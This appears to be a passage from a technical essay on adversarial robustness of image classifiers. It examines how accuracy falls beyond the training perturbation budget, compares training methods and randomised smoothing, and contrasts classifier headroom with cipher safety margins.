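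Two experiments suggest that thresholds are only part of the explanation. Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the same network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training failed above 0.3, although ideal thresholds would have worked at 0.4. A direct test would be to read the three thresholds from the published weights and attack the network just below and just above each one. If the explanation is right, the curve should fall in up to three stages.

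The filters may also cause gradient-based attacks to miss some adversarial examples. Below the threshold the output is constant, so its gradient is zero even when raising the pixel further would help the attack. This could explain why PGD did worse than the attack by Brendel and colleagues at 0.33, and why Mądry and colleagues report quite good accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 4.5, far above the median distance that Brendel and colleagues later found.

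### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at twice the training budget

The best published figures for photographs come from MadryLab, Mądry's research group. Its students released a software library called robustness in 2019, along with several trained models. They attacked each model with 20 and with 100 steps of PGD at several budgets. The table shows the 100-step results for the models trained under L∞ and adds the slopes.

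| Dataset and training budget | No attack | At the training budget | At twice the budget | Points lost per 1/255, up to the budget | Points lost per 1/255, from there to twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 17.62% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.38% | 12.73% | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 47.91% | 19.52% | 4.82% | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The CIFAR-10 model loses accuracy at a nearly steady rate as perturbations grow past its training budget of 8/255. Its accuracy fell 34 points, to 53%, by 8/255 and another 36 points, to 18%, by 16/255. A straight line through the clean accuracy and the accuracy at 8/255 predicts 19.6% at 16/255, two points more than the accuracy measured under PGD. The same method predicts 87% for the MNIST network at 0.33, where the measured accuracy was 49.1%, so it offers a simple way to distinguish a sudden drop from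 a steady decline.

On ImageNet, both models lose accuracy more slowly past the training budget, partly because they have little accuracy left to lose. The model trained at 8/255 drops 28.4 points within its budget, so it could lose at most the remaining 19.5 over the next 8/255. But its losses grow as a share of the images it still classified correctly, from 59% within the budget to 75% over the next 8/255. Evaluators should therefore report the accuracy at the budget along with the slope, since a gentle slope may just mean that the model already misclassifies most images.

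These measurements are spaced widely enough to miss a sharp drop in accuracy over a narrow range. The average slope would be the same if the CIFAR-10 model lost 15 points between 8/255 and 9/255 and the other 21 evenly after that.

### Closer measurements around 8/255 and 10/255

*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) gives CIFAR-10 results at closer intervals. One model was trained with MSD, which combines L1, L2 and L∞ attacks by choosing, at each step, the one that raises the loss most. Under 40-step PGD, the model's accuracy was 57.13% at 6/255, 48.69% at 8/255 and 39.97% at 10/255. It lost 4.2 points per 1/255 between 6/255 and 8/255, and 4.4 between 8/255 and 10/255. If the evaluation used all 10,000 test images, chance could account for that difference.

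However, 8/255 is the usual test budget for CIFAR-10, and this model may have been trained at a different one. Their ordinary L∞ model is a better test because they report training it at 10/255. The next table compares it with MSD, with a model trained at an L2 budget of 1.3, and with their own method, which trains with a penalty on the perturbation's L2 size instead of a fixed budget. All figures are points lost per 1/255 under 40-step PGD.

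| Model | 0 to 6/255 | 6 to 8/255 | 8 to 10/255 | 10 to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ training at 10/255 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| L2 training at 1.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| MSD | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 | – |
| Azizmalayeri and Rohban's method | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | – |

The L∞ model loses accuracy more slowly past its training budget, at 3.1 points per 1/255 compared with 3.8 before it. The L2 model's training ball contains every L∞ perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image up to just under 6/255, but only some of the larger ones. If accuracy dropped sharply at the edge of the training ball, the L2 model should lose accuracy much faster after 6/255 and the L∞ model much faster after 10/255. However, the L2 model's slope rises only from 4.0 to 4.4 points per 1/255, and the L∞ model's slope falls.

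### How much the choice of attack changes the slope

All the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet slopes so far come from PGD, and the true slopes past the budget are probably somewhat steeper. MadryLab's 100-step attack on the CIFAR-10 model left accuracy 0.2 points lower than the 20-step attack did at 8/255, and 0.5 points lower at 16/255. These differences are small, but they suggest that PGD falls further short of the worst case at larger budgets.

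Azizmalayeri and Rohban found a larger effect with a modified PGD, which takes larger steps for colour values with larger gradients. At 8/255 it reduced the L∞ model's accuracy from 53.41% to 52.06%, and at 16/255 from 27.19% to 24.01%. The average slope between the two budgets rose from 3.3 to 3.5 points per 1/255 for the L∞ model and from 3.5 to 4.1 for the L2 model. A stronger attack can thus make the curve noticeably steeper, but these changes are much too small to produce a cliff like the one on MNIST.

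Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on MadryLab's CIFAR-10 model, using 1,000 images at 8/255. They found an accuracy of 51.0%, compared with 53.29% in the library's own table. With so few images, chance may explain some of that gap.

### Stronger models

Scionis and colleagues plotted full robustness curves for 30 defences, including CIFAR-10 models that keep almost 68% accuracy at 8/255. They combined several minimum-norm attacks, using a total of 12,000 passes through the network per image. Their paper gives numerical accuracies only at the standard budgets, so the slopes past them can't be calculated directly.

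The area under a model's curve equals its mean adversarial distance, so the areas give a rough estimate of the best L∞ model's mean. Scionis and colleagues report every model's area as a percentage of the same reference area. The figure is 62.5% for MadryLab's CIFAR-10 model and 87.7% for the best L∞ model, so the best model's mean distance is about 1.4 times as large. Joining MadryLab's own PGD results with straight lines gives its model a mean distance of about 8.5/255, even without the part beyond 16/255. The best model's mean should therefore be about 12/255.

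This model withstands attacks at 8/255 on about 67% of the images. The part of the curve up to 8/255 contributes at most 8/255 to the mean distance of 12/255, so the images that withstand these attacks must contribute at least the other 4/255. Spread over 67% of the images, that is an average distance of at least 6/255 beyond the budget. Most of these images therefore can't fail just past 8/255 unless a few others are extremely robust. This estimate is inferred from rounded results and two different attacks. It makes a near-total collapse just past the budget unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller sharp drop.

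### Models trained at different budgets

In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained two CIFAR-10 networks with seven-step PGD, one at 8/255 and the other at 12/255, and attacked both across a range of budgets with 5, 10 and 20 steps of PGD. Each network did better than the other at budgets close to its own training budget. Their plot gives no numbers, but it shows that a model's training budget affects how its accuracy falls as the attack budget grows, even when there is no sudden drop.

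MadryLab's results show the same tendency, with some exceptions. Against attacks of 8/255, the ImageNet model trained at that budget reaches 19.52% accuracy, while the one trained at 4/255 reaches 12.73%. Against attacks of 4/255, they are almost equal, at 33.03% and 33.38% respectively. On CIFAR-10, the model trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 does slightly better than the one trained at 0.25 even when the attacker has only 0.25 (82.31% against 81.19%).

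Chan and colleagues also tested their own method, JARN, which trains a classifier so that the gradient of its loss with respect to an image looks like a natural picture. They combined it with one-step adversarial training and report that the combination beat both PGD-trained networks at higher budgets, though they confusingly give the range as 8/255 or less. The attack may not have converged, since going from 10 to 20 steps at 8/255 lowered the combined model's accuracy from 51.8% to 46.7%, while the ordinary PGD-trained network fell only from 47.3% to 45.9%. More steps might remove some or all of this advantage, so the result is weak evidence that JARN makes accuracy fall less steeply as the budget grows.

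### Whether training pushes distances to just past the budget

Common sense suggests that every adversarially trained model's accuracy should drop sharply just past epsilon. The loss doesn't directly reward correct answers outside the epsilon ball, so training should move the decision boundary just beyond the ball and leave it there.

The loss does reward some extra distance indirectly. Suppose that there are only two classes and that, at the worst point in the ball, the correct class leads by m. The cross-entropy loss at that point is

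$$L=\ln(1+e^{-m})$$

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is 0.69 when the correct class's logit leads the other by 0, 0.13 when it leads by 2, and 0.02 when it leads by 4. A larger lead at the edge of the training budget therefore keeps lowering the loss, though by less and less. If the lead shrinks by 0.5 for every further 1/255 of perturbation, a lead of 2 at the edge keeps the answer correct for another 4/255. The smallest perturbations that cause errors should then be spread over a range of sizes beyond the budget, instead of all falling just past it.

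A loss that rises slowly with epsilon doesn't guarantee that accuracy falls slowly. Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimated how fast the worst-case loss grows with the budget for several CIFAR-10 models. The average rate was 0.38 for their own method, 0.86 for L2 training and 0.63 for L∞ training. But between L2 budgets of 1.0 and 1.25, their model lost 7.7 points of accuracy, while the L2-trained model lost 6.4. Under L∞ attacks, their model also lost accuracy faster than the L∞-trained one. This can happen because accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, while the loss changes on every image, including those far from an error.

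If distances do cluster just past the budget, the effect should be strongest in models that withstand attacks on almost every image at that budget. The library gives results at twice the training budget for six of MadryLab's adversarially trained models, which allows a rough check. All the figures below come from 100-step PGD.

| Training data and budget | Accuracy at the budget | Slope after the budget divided by slope before | Share of surviving images lost by twice the budget |
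|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.25 | 81.2% | 1.6 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 70.1% | 1.4 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 53.3% | 1.1 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 1.0 | 52.6% | 1.2 | 66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 33.4% | 0.7 | 62% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 8/255 | 19.5% | 0.5 | 75% |

The higher a model's accuracy at its training budget, the more its curve tends to steepen afterwards. The MNIST network fits this pattern, with 88% accuracy and a ratio of about 36 just past its budget. The pattern is consistent with the explanation, but it could also arise without any effect of the training budget. If most distances lie around some middle value, the curve starts gently, becomes steeper and then levels off. A small budget falls in the early part, where the curve is still getting steeper, and a large one falls in the later part, where it levels off.

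MadryLab tested all three L2 models at the same budgets, which helps to separate these possibilities. The next table gives the points they lost per 0.1 of L2 distance.

| Training budget | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The model trained at 0.25 loses accuracy fastest between 0.5 and 1.0, well past its training budget. The other two curves also steepen gradually, with no sudden change at 0.5 or 1.0. The distances therefore seem to be spread broadly rather than concentrated just past the budget, although a narrow cliff could again lie between two measurements.

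### Training images and test images

The prediction of a cliff applies most directly to training images, because training moves those images away from the boundary. The CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues withstands attacks at 8/255 on nearly 100% of its training images but only about 46% of its test images. Almost all training images are therefore more than 8/255 from the boundary, while more than half of the test images are not.

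On training images, the curve must be almost flat up to 8/255 and fall somewhere beyond that. If it then fell as fast as it does for MadryLab's model on test images, by 4.5 points per 1/255, the change in slope would resemble the one on MNIST. It could also fall later or more gradually. None of the works above reports this curve, so a sharp drop on training images is still a prediction.

An evaluator could easily test this by running the same minimum-norm attack on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images and comparing the two sets of distances. If the training distances cluster between 8/255 and 10/255 and the test distances don't, the steady slope on test images comes from the network's failure to generalise its robustness to new images. In that case, a future model that generalises better could have higher accuracy at 8/255 and a steeper drop just past it.

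## Training for headroom, and how large a budget still makes sense

The simplest way to train a classifier for accuracy past the nominal budget is to train it at a larger budget than the designer plans to claim, much as a cipher designer adds rounds. The extra robustness usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it stops being useful once the perturbations are large enough to change what the picture shows.

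### Training above the required budget

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, call this option overdesigning. They trained a CIFAR-10 network at each L∞ budget from 1/255 to 12/255 and attacked each one with 20-step PGD. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with ordinary damage such as noise, blur and fog. The table shows results for four of the twelve networks.

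| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 12/255 | Ordinary damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.09% | 65.46% | 36.20% | 15.48% | 80.19% |
| 8/255 | 84.63% | 68.50% | 48.77% | 31.17% | 75.46% |
| 10/255 | 83.32% | 66.88% | 51.08% | 35.74% | 72.62% |
| 12/255 | 83.50% | 65.20% | 52.53% | 39.27% | 69.37% |

Suppose a designer claims robustness at 8/255 and sets a floor of 40%. Interpolating between the measured points gives a headroom of 1.9/255 for the network trained at 8/255 and 3.8/255 for the one trained at 12/255. The network trained at 12/255 also does 3.8 points better at the claimed budget.

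A larger training budget doesn't always help. Against attacks of 4/255, training at 8/255 works best, and training at 12/255 works slightly worse than training at 4/255. For attacks of 6/255, Sridhar and colleagues name 11/255 as the best training budget in one place and 9/255 in another, while accuracy in their results table is highest at 10/255. Accuracy at these three budgets is within half a point, so the exact choice hardly matters. For attacks of 8/255, accuracy was still rising at 12/255, the largest budget they tried. A wider network peaked at 10/255, with 55.81% accuracy, compared to 53.72% when trained at 8/255.

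Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.1 points. One reason to doubt that robustness sacrifices so little accuracy is that the undefended network reached just 85.58%, when the same type of network normally exceeds 93%. It was trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), but the schedule would not have lowered the learning rate until epoch 75. Compared with a properly trained undefended network, each of the defended versions loses closer to ten points.

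The second reason is the shape of the curve. The network trained at 12/255 falls from a clean accuracy of 83.50% to 71.01% under an attack of only 2/255, then loses just 5.8 points over the next 2/255. Extending the later slope back to zero would give a clean accuracy of about 77%. Either this network is unusually sensitive to tiny changes or the clean figure is too high. The results on ordinary damage also suggest that training at the larger budget does real harm, because they fall by six points between training at 8/255 and at 12/255. Training at 2/255 gave the best result on ordinary damage, 81.97%.

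### Starting from a model trained at a smaller budget

Training from random weights can fail at large budgets. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that the loss on attacked training images barely fell on MNIST once the budget exceeded about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser or PGD settings made little difference. Starting from a network with ordinary training didn't help either, but starting from one already trained at a smaller budget did, and five more epochs at the larger budget were then enough.

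They compared two such networks on CIFAR-10 with MadryLab's model, using 200 steps of PGD.

| Training budget | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 (MadryLab) | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The second network gains 14 points of accuracy at 16/255 and loses 12 on unaltered images, which may be a fair exchange for a designer who cares about robustness at 16/255. The third is nearly useless because it misclassifies two thirds of unaltered images, and its 16% accuracy at 32/255 is only six points better than guessing among ten classes.

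To explain why the starting point matters, Shaeiri and colleagues looked at the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here θ₀ is the initial weights, θ₁ is the final weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. With random initial weights and a large budget, the loss has humps along this line, so gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches the good solution. With initial weights trained on a smaller budget, the loss slopes down fairly smoothly. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because a straight line is only one path through a space with millions of dimensions. Raising epsilon gradually from zero during a single training run also worked on MNIST.

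The most striking gains were on MNIST, where accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.4 rose from 15% to 90% while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 98%. The results table stops at 0.4, so it doesn't show whether the sharp drop in accuracy past 0.3 has disappeared or moved to a larger budget.

Some of their other MNIST results show how easily PGD can miss perturbations at these sizes. At an L2 distance of 5, they report 60% accuracy for the new network and 30% for one trained at 0.3. The 30% figure is hard to believe, because Brendel and colleagues fooled the MNIST challenge network, also trained at 0.3, on half of the images with L2 perturbations of 1.15 or less. Shaeiri and colleagues also found that training seemed to succeed at budgets of 0.5 and above. They recognise that this should be impossible, since an attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same grey square.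 The attack used in training must have failed to find the grey square, so they changed its settings.

### Varying epsilon during training

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed a remedy for the sharp drop in robustness beyond the training budget. The trainer starts each attack with a small epsilon and raises it until the attack succeeds or epsilon reaches a maximum, rather than keeping it fixed. The network then trains on the first adversarial example the attack finds, so images closer to the decision boundary get smaller perturbations. Wong and colleagues argue that this extends robustness beyond a single threshold without harming the network by training it on examples that nobody could classify.

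Wasserstein distance measures a perturbation by how much brightness moves between pixels and how far it moves. At a distance of 0.1, an attacker can move 10% of an image's total brightness by one pixel. For CIFAR-10, each training attack started with a budget of 0.01 and multiplied it by 1.5 after every five steps, so the budget would reach 0.38 by step 50. The resulting network correctly classified 80.69% of unaltered images and 76% of images attacked at a distance of 0.1. An ordinary network scored 94.70% and 3%, respectively.

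These figures show that training against the Wasserstein attack works, though it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points. Wong and colleagues didn't compare their network with one trained at a fixed epsilon, so we can't tell from these figures whether varying epsilon removes a cliff. The same schedule would be easy to try on MNIST under L∞, where the cliff is well documented.

MMA training, by Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), takes the idea of per-example budgets further. For each image the network classifies correctly, the trainer looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, then lowers the loss at that point. This pushes the boundary away from the image, with the aim of increasing its minimal adversarial distance up to a limit. The area under the robustness curve is the mean of these distances, so MMA training comes close to optimising the curve directly.

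MMA training has mixed results under AutoAttack. On MNIST at 0.3, it keeps 91.40% accuracy, compared with 88.50% for the network by Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scores lower than their network both under attack (41.44% versus 44.04%) and on unaltered images (84.36% versus 87.14%). Its designers had reported 47.18% under attack at 8/255. The attack's loss mattered a great deal, since APGD left 50.12% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.74% with the targeted DLR loss. These results cover only the usual budgets. A method that spreads distances more widely could do worse at 8/255 and still do better at 12/255, which only a full curve of accuracy against budget would show.

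### The claim that training at 4/255 works best against 8/255

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, reached the opposite conclusion from Sridhar and colleagues. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets from 1/255 to 12/255 and attacked them all at 8/255. Training at 4/255 gave the best result. Under 200 steps of PGD with a margin-based loss, the best network trained at 4/255 kept 60.3% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for the best one trained at 8/255 and 48.1% for their copy of the network by Mądry and colleagues. Their best network also classified 92.9% of unaltered images correctly. If this were right, a designer could get more robustness and more clean accuracy by training at half the required budget.

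Their method uses a one-step attack on each image and also alters its label, so that the network learns a less confident answer. They wanted gradients to be small, reasoning that gradient-based attacks would then probably fail no matter how many steps they took. This comes close to describing gradient masking. They checked for masking and thought they had avoided it, because black-box attacks were less effective than white-box ones and going from 200 attack steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only about one point.

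AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of the network trained at 4/255 from the published 66.9% (measured with 20-step PGD) to 26.93%, 17 points below that of the network it had seemed to beat. Accuracy was 69.62% under APGD with cross-entropy but 29.10% under the minimum-norm attack FAB. It was 66.77% under the black-box Square Attack, so black-box attacks were weak against this network, but this did not show that the network was robust.

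The new tests covered only networks trained at 4/255, so they don't show how the one trained at 8/255 would rank, but they do remove the evidence for the original claim. With ordinary adversarial training, Sridhar and colleagues found the reverse of that claim, with 36.20% for training at 4/255 and 48.77% at 8/255.

### Aligned gradients and dummy classes

In adversarially trained networks, the gradient with respect to the image often looks meaningful to people. For example, changing a picture of a cat along the gradient towards the class "dog" adds features that resemble a dog. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, asked whether such gradients would make a network robust without training on attacked images. They added a loss term that penalizes differences in direction between the network's gradients and a set of reference gradients. The best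 references came from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

They hoped that this network would cope better with large perturbations because it is trained without a fixed epsilon. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L∞ 8/255 | L∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
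| Aligned gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 30.43% | 23.97% | 1.92% |
| Adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | 82.49% | 56.57% | 25.26% | 37.59% | 8.02% |
| Adversarial, L2 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 18.81% | 19.63% | 0.50% |

At an L2 distance of 1.0, aligned gradients beat both adversarially trained networks. But at 16/255 under L∞ they do much worse than adversarial training in the same norm, and they lower accuracy on unaltered images by 15 points. The comparison networks are also weak. MadryLab's model trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 keeps 69.24% accuracy at that budget under AutoAttack, over eight points more than the comparison version. At 1.0 it keeps about 40% under PGD, well above 30.43%. MadryLab used a larger network and PGD is a weaker attack, but the advantage of aligned gradients at large budgets may come entirely from a poor baseline.

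AutoAttack is a good first test for this method but may not be enough, because three of its four attacks follow gradients, which the training deliberately changes. An adaptive attack could start from perturbations that fool a different robust network, or from points far from the original image, where the training never shaped the gradients. JARN, Chan and colleagues' method for making gradients look like natural pictures, is a precedent. Without extra adversarial training, a JARN network had a published accuracy of 15.5%. AutoAttack reduced this to 0.26%, although FAB alone would have left it at 58.13%.

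Aligned gradients look more useful as an addition to adversarial training. When Ganz and colleagues added their term to TRADES, accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.54% to 45.78% and clean accuracy by 1.55 points. But the published TRADES model reaches 53.08% without the term at almost the same budget.

Some defences add a dummy class for each real one, so a network with ten classes has twenty outputs. During training, the network is allowed to assign attacked cat images to the dummy cat class, and the finished system counts that answer as "cat". This gives the network more freedom, but it can also misdirect an attack. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 3 for dog. An attack designed only to lower the cat score relative to the others will probably raise dummy cat, the nearest competitor. This improves the attack's loss, but the system still answers "cat".

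A suitable adaptive attack merges each pair of outputs first, for example by taking the higher of the two scores, and then maximises

$$\max_{j\neq y}\,\max(z_j,\,z'_j)-\max(z_y,\,z'_y)$$

where z is a real class's score and z′ is the score of its dummy. A large gain past the budget counts for little until the defence has faced an attack of this kind.

### Randomised smoothing

With all of these methods, the evaluator still has to search for perturbations that might fool the network. Randomised smoothing gives a proof instead, and the defender can choose how large a perturbation the proof covers. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, classifies many noisy copies with an ordinary network, and returns the most common answer. The network normally trains on images with the same amount of noise.

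Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of an image gets the winning answer. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r, that probability can fall, but never below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case occurs when the network's decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's move. The answer can't change while this probability is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

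$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5, an image has a certified radius of 0.64 if the classifier gives 90% of its noisy copies the same label, and 1.16 if it gives 99% the same label. Doubling σ would double the radius if this share, p, stayed the same, but more noise hides more of the image, so p falls.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs at three noise levels. The table gives the share of images that the system classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The last column shows the largest radius their procedure could certify.

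| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 3.81 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 extends the curve to much larger radii but lowers accuracy at radius 0 by 23 points. The guarantee is also smaller than it may look. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changing each by only 0.66/255 produces a total change with an L2 length of 1.0.

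The sudden drops to zero look like cliffs, but they come from the measurement. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computed a lower bound on p with a 0.1% chance of error. The best possible outcome is that all the copies agree. The lower bound is then 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and the radius is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(0.001^{1/100000}\right)\approx 3.81\,\sigma$$

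If the true p for an image were 0.999999, its real certified radius at σ = 0.5 would be 2.38, but the procedure would never report more than 1.91. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. An evaluator should therefore mark this limit on a certified curve and not attribute the drop there to the classifier.

### When a perturbation changes the class

A budget of 0.5 under L∞ is always too large, as the grey squares show. It is harder to find the point below 0.5 where robustness stops making sense.

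Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 54/255 (0.212) apart in L∞ distance, and the closest test and training images with different labels are 56/255 apart. An image halfway between the two training images is 27/255 from each. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it can't be robust at 27/255 on both training images. Below 27/255, no two training images conflict in this way.

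The usual budget of 8/255 is far below this limit, so in principle some classifier could be both accurate and robust on all of these images. But the distance between classes is a weak guide to sensible budgets. It is measured only between pictures in the dataset, and a perturbation can make a cat unrecognisable long before it reaches a known picture of a dog. It is also the distance between only the closest pair, so although a few pairs may conflict at 32/255, that can't explain why the network by Shaeiri and colleagues scored only 16% there.

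Shaeiri and colleagues prove that finding the best possible robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows exactly how images and labels are distributed. Simple cases are easier. Suppose that two equally common classes differ only in average brightness, by +μ or −μ in each of d independent pixel values, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. The best classifier adds up all the values and checks the sign. An attacker can shift every value by ε towards the other class, which leaves an accuracy of

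$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,(\mu-\varepsilon)}{s}\right)\quad\text{for }\varepsilon<\mu$$

With d = 3,072, μ = 20/255 and s = 60/255, the best possible classifier's accuracy falls from 96.8% at 18/255 to 50% at 20/255, which is no better than guessing. No training could remove this drop. Real pixels are far from independent, so this doesn't predict a limit for photographs, but it shows that a steep drop can come from the task as well as from the training.

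Robustness becomes a fault once the budget is large enough for a perturbation to change the correct answer. A robustness curve measures accuracy against the original label, so if an attacker redraws a 3 until people read it as an 8, a classifier that still answers "3" counts as robust even though its answer is now wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such cases invariance-based adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered MNIST digits within budgets at which some networks were provably robust. Human labellers assigned many of the altered digits to a new class, but the networks kept their original answers, as their certificates guaranteed. Training against ordinary adversarial examples made this kind of error more common. The 90% that Shaeiri and colleagues report at 0.4 on MNIST may therefore include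 some answers that a person would mark wrong.

For CIFAR-10, attacks may begin to change an image's correct label near the standard budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that keeps 74% accuracy at this budget under AutoAttack. They predicted, by extrapolating from networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, that accuracy would level off at about 90%. To find out why, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer match their labels.

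The study was small, and the 90% figure is an estimate from selected images. If it is roughly right, 8/255 already changes the class of about one image in ten, even though researchers chose that budget to keep labels unchanged. The share can only be higher at 16/255. An evaluator who reports headroom should therefore ask people to label a sample of attacked images at each budget, and stop the curve, or at least mark it, where their labels begin to differ from the originals.

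Designers can also allow for such changes during training. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) aim at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 with "oracle-aligned" training, where the oracle is a human observer. Ordinary training at that budget keeps the original label even when the attack has changed what a person would see. Their method uses a measure of perceptual similarity to produce some attacked images that should still look like the original class. For attacks that may have changed the class, it trains towards a softer mixture of answers. They report better accuracy than earlier methods at both 16/255 and 8/255. RobustBench lists an early version with 85.32% accuracy on unaltered images and 58.04% at 8/255, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES, so the method does not seem to reduce clean accuracy at the standard budget.

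## What headroom in a classifier would and would not show

A cipher's safety margin protects it against better attacks, while a classifier's headroom protects it against larger perturbations. A classifier can have one kind of protection without the other. The MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues has lost very little accuracy to better attacks over the years, yet it lost almost half of its remaining accuracy when the perturbation budget grew by a tenth.

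### Who chooses the number

An attacker can choose epsilon when attacking a classifier, but can't reduce the number of rounds in a cipher that protects real traffic, because the designer fixes that number and the sender's software always runs all of them. If an online classifier accepts any picture, a user can send one that differs from the original by 12/255 instead of 8/255. Such an attack doesn't contradict the designers' claim about 8/255, but a real opponent could carry it out, unlike a reduced-round attack. In this respect, headroom matters more directly in practice than a safety margin does.

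The training budget is a closer match for the number of rounds because the designer of a classifier chooses it, but the match is still poor. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) note in *CryptanalysisBench*, a test of how well language models attack ciphers, that removing rounds weakens a cipher monotonically, so a shorter version is never harder to break. A larger training budget does not always make a network more robust. In the experiments by Sridhar and colleagues, the network trained at 12/255 did slightly worse against attacks of 4/255 than the one trained at 4/255.

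Extra rounds also only make a cipher slower, and anyone with the key still recovers every message exactly. But a classifier trained at a larger perturbation budget usually gets more ordinary pictures wrong. Carlini says in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that a machine-learning model has to be useful first, while a cipher only has to resist attacks.

### What one more step costs the attacker

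Fluri and colleagues put the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES at roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 time. The five- and six-round attacks are newer and faster than those described earlier. On these figures, the sixth round multiplies the attacker's work by about 17 million, and the seventh multiplies it by a further billion billion or so.

PGD takes the same number of steps at 8/255 and 9/255, but on MadryLab's CIFAR-10 model the larger budget should fool the network on another four or five images in a hundred. Each additional 1/255 of headroom therefore corresponds to a share of images rather than to extra work for the attacker, which is what a spare cipher round adds.

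One could also measure a classifier's resistance by the work needed to attack it, but the numbers are small. In his 2018 keynote talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, reports that a black-box attack on a CIFAR-10 network needed about 60,000 queries per image on average, or roughly 2^16. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack needed 82 iterations.

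In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject attack time as a measure of robustness. They argue that a defence is no more robust just because it takes ten seconds to attack instead of one. They also object to threat models that cap the attacker at a few thousand iterations.

Their argument points to a basic difference between the two fields. Anyone can find an AES key by trying them all, so the amount of work is the only protection a cipher offers. An image is safe from a white-box attacker only if no adversarial example exists within the budget. Where one exists, finding it rarely takes much computing once someone has worked out a suitable attack. (Query costs can still matter for an online service that blocks suspicious accounts.)

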